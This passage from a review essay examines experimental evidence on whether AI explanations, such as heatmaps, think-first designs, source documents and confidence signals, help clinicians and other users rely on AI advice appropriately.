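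Two of the other hospital studies had more encouraging results. Ud Din and colleagues report that doctors at three centres graded narrowed neck arteries significantly more accurately with an explained AI, but they do not say how much of the improvement came from the explanation rather than the AI's grade. In a study of pregnancy scans at six hospitals, 46 clinicians judged the explanations useful in about three-quarters of cases, though this is again an opinion about the explanations.

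### Can clinicians spot a biased model?

Regulators hope explanations will let clinicians notice when an AI is using bad reasons. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

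All participants first assessed two patients without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six more with AI predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a deliberately biased one. The study randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with all six predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The article *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, so they coloured the bones rather than the lungs. A clinician who believed the heatmap had good reason to distrust the prediction.

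| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Ordinary model with heatmaps | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy far more than the ordinary model improved it, and heatmaps did not significantly lessen that harm. The estimated benefit of the heatmaps was 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point improvement would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

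This study provides stronger evidence than most in the review because it had a large sample, random assignment, an AI-only condition and a model that made realistic errors. Its main limitation is that clinicians saw only three patients with the biased model. Someone who used the same software for months might notice that it kept diagnosing pneumonia in very old patients.

Experiments with specialists give similar results. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tested 92 radiologists on mammograms. Ud Din and colleagues report that neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numbers made the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. They left the experiment out of their tally because it used hand-designed explanations. In the skin-disease study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, clinicians did best when they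 saw the prediction without an explanation, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

### When doctors reject good advice

An experiment on brain scans gives more support to explanations. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees to look for bleeding in the brain. Each participant read the same 50 scans in three sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. Annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice and improved their diagnoses, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

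*The Lancet Digital Health* published what appears to be the same study in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the AI was right on 80% of the scans, and that correct, annotated advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. A doctor who is right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time with such advice.

The odds ratio of 1.84 compares annotated advice with no AI, so it combines the effect of the annotations with whatever the doctors gained from the prediction itself. It also covers only cases where the advice was correct, so it excludes any harm the annotations did by supporting a wrong answer.

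The main finding was that participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice. This may partly reflect how often the AI was right. The table shows the mistakes a doctor would make in 50 scans if they rejected 20% of an AI's correct answers and followed 50% of its wrong ones.

| AI's accuracy | Mistakes from rejecting correct advice | Mistakes from following wrong advice |
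|---|---|---|
| 80% (right on 40 scans) | 8 | 5 |
| 50% (right on 25 scans) | 5 | 12.5 |

In both rows, this doctor is much worse at handling wrong advice than correct advice, but with the better AI, underreliance still causes more errors. Whether a hospital should worry more about overreliance or underreliance therefore depends on both how often its AI is wrong and how its doctors behave.

Other research finds that doctors also make too little use of good advice. *Calibrating Reliance*, which covers more than 300 medical professionals and six kinds of diagnosis, found that ignoring the AI was more common and more damaging than following it too readily. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and, on average, did no better with them than without them.

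The results of the brain-scan experiment and Jabbour and colleagues' study conflict less than their headlines suggest. In both, clinicians made somewhat better use of good advice when it came with explanations, though in Jabbour and colleagues' study the extra gain was only 1.5 points and the intervals overlap. Neither study gives good evidence that explanations help clinicians reject bad advice. The explanations also differed in how easily a doctor could check them. A doctor can check whether there is blood at the spot marked on a brain scan, but has to work out from a heatmap over the collarbones that the model has been estimating the patient's age.

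Annotations like these seem worth trying in a hospital whose doctors often overrule an accurate AI. But Jabbour and colleagues' results give little reason to rely on heatmaps for protection against a faulty model.

### Fraud analysts and the realism of the test

Outside medicine, two linked studies of fraud detection show how much the answer can depend on the experiment. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on professional analysts who decide whether online purchases are fraudulent, using real transactions and a model already in service. The analysts worked first with the transaction data alone, then with the model's score as well, and then with the score and an explanation from one of three feature-attribution methods (LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter).

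The analysts were more accurate with any of the three kinds of explanation than with the score alone. But they were most accurate, and slowest, when they had only the data and no AI. A study without that condition would have found only that explanations helped.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) built on this work in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. The first experiment was already realistic by the field's standards, with real analysts, data and software, but parts of its set-up still differed from how a company would use the model. The new team changed those parts, tested the same three explanation methods and found no evidence that any of them helped.

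One change was to judge decisions by the money at stake. Every mistake lowers accuracy by the same amount, but a company loses as much by approving one fraudulent order for $2,000 as by approving a hundred for $20. If an explanation helps analysts with many small orders but misleads them on a few large ones, it can raise their accuracy and still cost the company money.

The second result weakens the positive half of the first, and it means that recruiting professionals is not enough to make an experiment realistic. But it concerns three general-purpose methods on one task, so it does not prove that explanations are useless to fraud analysts.

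### What changes between the laboratory and the workplace

**Time.** Jin and colleagues' survey took 30 to 40 minutes, or at most about a minute and a half per scan, and the surgeons could do it whenever they liked. An emergency doctor has to fit an explanation between patients and interruptions, so some may skip it and others may rely on it because they have no time to examine the image themselves. Explanations don't necessarily save time, either. Yesil reports that participants in the brain-scan experiment read scans less than two seconds faster with correct annotated advice than without AI, not a significant difference. The fraud analysts' best decisions were also their slowest, so a company might reasonably accept slightly worse ones to get through more orders.

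In the X-ray experiment with hand-drawn arrows, Gaube and colleagues point out that participants knew their diagnosis would not affect a real patient. This could bias results in either direction. With a patient's health at risk, a doctor might check an explanation more carefully, or might follow the AI to avoid having to justify overruling it. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues came closer to real conditions in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), which tested 19 intensive-care doctors in a hospital's simulation suite. The doctors chose prescriptions before and after they saw the AI's advice. According to Ud Din and colleagues, they did not look at explanations more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

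**Base rates.** Experiments usually include a far higher share of diseased cases than doctors see in normal work. In *Deep Learning System Boosts Radiologist Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, radiologists with AI support detected about 94% of brain bleeds and correctly cleared about 92% of the other scans. The sample had an unusually high share of bleeds. If only 2% of scans showed a bleed, radiologists reading 1,000 scans would find 19 of the 20 bleeds and raise about 77 false alarms. Only about one in five alarms would be real, compared with more than nine in ten if half of the scans showed a bleed. An explanation that makes doctors more willing to accept an alarm could therefore look helpful in the experiment but cause many needless follow-up tests in the hospital.

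The AI's error rate may be just as artificial. Sümer and colleagues chose photographs so that the network was wrong on a third of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which a simulated AI gave ten correct suggestions, to build radiologists' confidence in it, and was then wrong on 12 of the next 40. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the AI was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. Researchers need many mistakes to measure how people respond to them, but the overall accuracy in such an experiment does not predict accuracy with a system that errs once in fifty cases. With so few errors, users might also stop looking for them.

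Doctors normally have more information about a patient than they are given in an experiment. The surgeons in Jin and colleagues' study judged tumours from scans, whereas surgeons planning treatment also consider the patient's symptoms and other characteristics. Agarwal and colleagues found that background information unavailable to the AI improved radiologists' performance on average, while the AI's predictions did not. Such information could help a doctor see that an explanation doesn't fit the patient, and an experiment that withholds it can't detect this benefit.

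**Training.** Two-thirds of the participants in Jabbour and colleagues' study did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Someone who doesn't know that a model might use age as a shortcut will learn little from a heatmap over a patient's bones. A hospital could teach its staff what such a heatmap means and show them examples of the model's past mistakes, but whether that would be enough is unknown. The effect of long practice is also unknown. None of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review followed clinicians over time to see whether they became better at using explanations or stopped reading them.

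## How can explanations be presented so that people check the AI before acting?

Many people barely look at an explanation before they act on the AI's answer. Designs that make them think first, or that give them something to check the answer against, can reduce overreliance. The gains so far are modest, and some of these designs also make people reject correct advice more often.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered by accident how little people read AI explanations. They asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants chose an answer, saw the suggestion of an AI that was right on 11 of 15 students, and chose again. Most also saw a feature attribution, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text. As an attention check, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling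 participants to pick the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed this instruction. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

This was not necessarily carelessness, since people had little reason to read on. The hidden instruction came with the easiest student, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Throughout the experiment, people made their final choice in about half the time when the AI agreed with them. A user who makes the same mistake as the AI will therefore probably skip the explanation that could have exposed it.

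Explanations that took longer to read also did not make people check the AI better. People took 1.9 times as long over their final choice with highlighting as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a text, although all three contained the same kind of information. The texts also made people much more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw texts switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 73.3% when the AI was wrong and they were right. They seem to have taken a detailed reason as a sign that the AI was right, whatever the reason was. These subgroup figures are exploratory, and Spillner and colleagues did not test the difference between them.

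### Making people think first

Hospitals sometimes use checklists or compulsory pauses to stop doctors from settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people who used a simulated AI:

- **Decide first:** people gave their own answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
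- **Wait:** people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **Ask:** people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, and one of them also showed a notice when the AI was unsure. Another group worked without AI.

Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and showed how much carbohydrate each of four replacements would save and how similar its flavour was. The AI was right on 75% of the meals. On the others, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, so anyone who compared its list with the photograph could notice, for example, that the rice was missing.

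The table shows how people did on the first step, finding the main source of carbohydrate.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Think-first designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The think-first designs reduced overreliance by a statistically significant 16 percentage points, but people who used them still caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes than people who never saw its suggestion. The three designs did not differ significantly. No group saw the AI's suggestions without explanations, so the experiment could not test whether the explanations themselves helped.

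Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also seem to have rejected more good advice. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the main source of carbohydrate about 72% of the time with immediate explanations and 67% with the think-first designs. Because the AI was right three times out of four, this small loss cancelled most of the larger gain from the cases where it was wrong. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have scored about 40% with immediate explanations and 47% with the think-first designs.

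Spillner and colleagues found signs of the same drawback. The longer people had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to give it up. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer about half the time.

People rated the think-first designs as more complex than ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked the think-first designs slightly less, but these differences were not significant. Participants who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong.

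### People who enjoy effortful thinking

"Need for cognition" is psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split participants into a higher and a lower half. When the AI was wrong, the think-first designs raised the share of fully correct answers, including the best replacement, from 2% to 11% in the higher half and from 3% to 6% in the lower half. Only the increase in the higher half was significant.

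The researchers conclude that think-first designs mostly benefit people who already do better at these tasks, and could widen the gap between them and others. The evidence for this is limited. On the first step alone, both halves improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other does not show that the groups differ. People in the higher half trusted the AI less with the think-first designs (3.56 versus 3.89), while the lower half's trust did not change.

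A later analysis, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), found that changing the explanation could have opposite effects on the two kinds of people. It combined data from 242 people who judged loan or job applications. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, which is its estimate of how likely it is to be right. Some also saw a local explanation, here a feature attribution for the application they were judging. The others saw rules or a summary of how the model generally behaves.

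When the AI was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds that people would decide correctly, and a local explanation multiplied them by about 1.5. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the effect of a local explanation depended on the user:

| Enjoyment of effortful thinking | Followed the wrong answer, general explanation | Followed the wrong answer, local explanation |
|---|---|---|
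| Lower | 28% | 11% |
| Higher | 17% | 24% |

A feature attribution may help a less analytical person easily see that something is wrong, while a more analytical person may use it to justify the AI's answer. But the result was barely significant (p = 0.041) and is based on only 133 decisions. The percentages are also uncertain, since the paper's statistical model implies that about 81% of the less analytical people who judged job applications with a general explanation followed the wrong answer.

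In Cau and Spano's other 2025 paper, *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, 288 people judged loan applications. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking and those who did not showed no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort. High AI confidence made people rely on the AI more, while feature attributions did not make them more accurate. The two papers appear to share some data, so they are not independent. So far, designers have little basis for tailoring explanations to how much people enjoy effortful thinking.

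### Alternatives to justifying one answer

Most explanations give reasons for the answer the AI has chosen. Researchers have tested several designs that give users something else to work with.

| What the user sees | What the user can do that a heatmap does not allow | Time | Share of AI advice that was wrong in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for and against each option | Examine an answer the AI does not favour | No increase in one study | Included wrong advice |
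| Separate advice from each data source | See which source to look at again | Not compared; everyone spent at least 20 seconds per case | 25% |
| Documents behind the answer | Check whether they support the answer | Not compared; limit of five minutes per claim | 50% |
| The AI's accuracy on similar cases | Judge how often such answers are right | Not compared; one more number to read | 20% |

#### Evidence for and against each option

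Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always recommends an answer and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering, then gives evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most AI support works like Bluster and should work more like Prudence, without recommending an answer. Miller calls this approach hypothesis-driven support, or evaluative AI.

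*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool of this kind for photographs of skin. If a doctor suspects that a spot is a harmless mole, the tool can list visual features that count for and against that diagnosis. A heatmap for "melanoma" would show only where the model found support for melanoma. Miller recommends the approach for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore, which would rule out much routine work.

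Miller's paper reports no experiment, and later experiments have had mixed results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments in which people shown evidence decided more accurately and relied less on wrong advice than people shown a recommendation with an explanation, but also rejected correct advice slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) notes that this improvement took people no extra time, but found no significant improvement in its own experiment, where participants had to request the evidence and made little use of it.

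*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared five designs among 290 people who looked for themes in texts. The designs ranged from no AI to evidence without a recommendation. The study measured how well people could detect a theme separately from how readily they answered "yes". As the title indicates, designs can produce similar performance and still bias people towards one answer, which an accuracy score alone would not show.

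Keeping the AI's recommendation and adding an argument against it may be a workable compromise. In Palod and colleagues' experiment with science problems, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides than when they saw only the answer.

#### Advice split by data source

An AI that uses several kinds of data normally combines them into one answer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1, a language model. Some saw only its combined verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on specifications such as mileage. If those two conflict, a buyer can look again at the photographs for damage that the specifications would not mention.

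Written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but splitting the advice had no significant effect on accuracy. With split advice, people followed correct advice more often (74.7% versus 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% versus 41.9%).

The harm arose when the two verdicts agreed. Showing them in these cases reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference (46.2% versus 46.7%). People apparently treated agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and the researchers had chosen cars for which agreement was unrelated to accuracy. In other systems, conflict may indicate error. The researchers suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict and telling users what the conflict means for the AI's reliability.

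#### The documents behind the answer

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check with help from Qwen2.5, a language model. For each claim, people saw the model's verdict and certainty, and could open the two documents it had used. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty.

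People could compare the verdict with its source when the documents were open. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The documents included the fuller quotation behind this claim, in which a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less.

People said they had used the documents in 67.8% of decisions and the explanations in 51.8%. The figure for explanations is low partly because it includes a group that saw no real explanation, only a sentence repeating the verdict and certainty. In the two groups with real explanations, people said they used them about 60% of the time. People who saw explanations of uncertainty said they used the explanations and the documents about equally often.

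People also used explanations partly as a substitute for the documents. They opened all of the documents 83% of the time without explanations and 55% to 57% of the time with them. Opening fewer documents did not clearly make them more likely to use the model's wrong verdicts, which they did 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of uncertainty. The type of explanation had no significant effect on reliance. Every group could open the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents themselves reduced overreliance.

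The documents opened beside the verdict, which probably encouraged people to read them, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study with links to outside pages, in which people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. But people who read a document may still judge it badly. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

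#### Reliability on similar cases

A user can also decide how much to trust an answer without knowing the reasons for it. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to judge whether a person earned more than $80,000. The AI was a random forest that was right in 80% of cases. The researchers trained a decision tree on its past successes and failures to sort the people being judged into groups that the AI judged well or badly. Users could then see, for example, that the AI was right about 82.5% of similar people.

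| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Answer and the AI's confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the groups in the last two rows did significantly better than people without AI. Showing confidence raised people's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points compared with showing the AI's answer alone. Showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases raised it by 2.5 points, or about one more correct decision in 40. Information about the individual case therefore seems more useful than an overall accuracy figure, but the more elaborate measure of accuracy on similar cases did no better than ordinary confidence.

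Both signals helped only when they were right. Of the AI's eight mistakes, the researchers chose four with a low signal and four with a misleadingly high one. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, people who saw either signal followed fewer of the mistakes with a low signal and more of those with a high one. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), which uses the experiment to advise hospitals, describes accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results do not support this, because in those cases the signal increased overreliance and was not significantly better than ordinary confidence. The participants were also members of the public, not doctors.

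### What makes an explanation practical

A practical explanation has to be easy to access, quick to check, and visibly different when the AI is wrong. A list of recognised ingredients can meet these conditions, because users can spot a mistake when an ingredient is missing. Two agreeing verdicts on a used car were just as quick to read, but they looked the same whether the AI was right or wrong.

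Checking also has to fit the time available. A 30-second wait before each answer would add 100 minutes a day for someone who handles 200 cases. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using such measures only where they are likely to improve the decision. If the wait applied only to the 20 cases where the AI was least confident, it would add 10 minutes.

But this would miss the AI's confident mistakes, which people are also more likely to accept when they see confidence scores. A company could add a random sample of confident cases, which would take 30 seconds each. None of these experiments tested such a mixture or measured whether people keep checking once a delay or an extra click has become routine.
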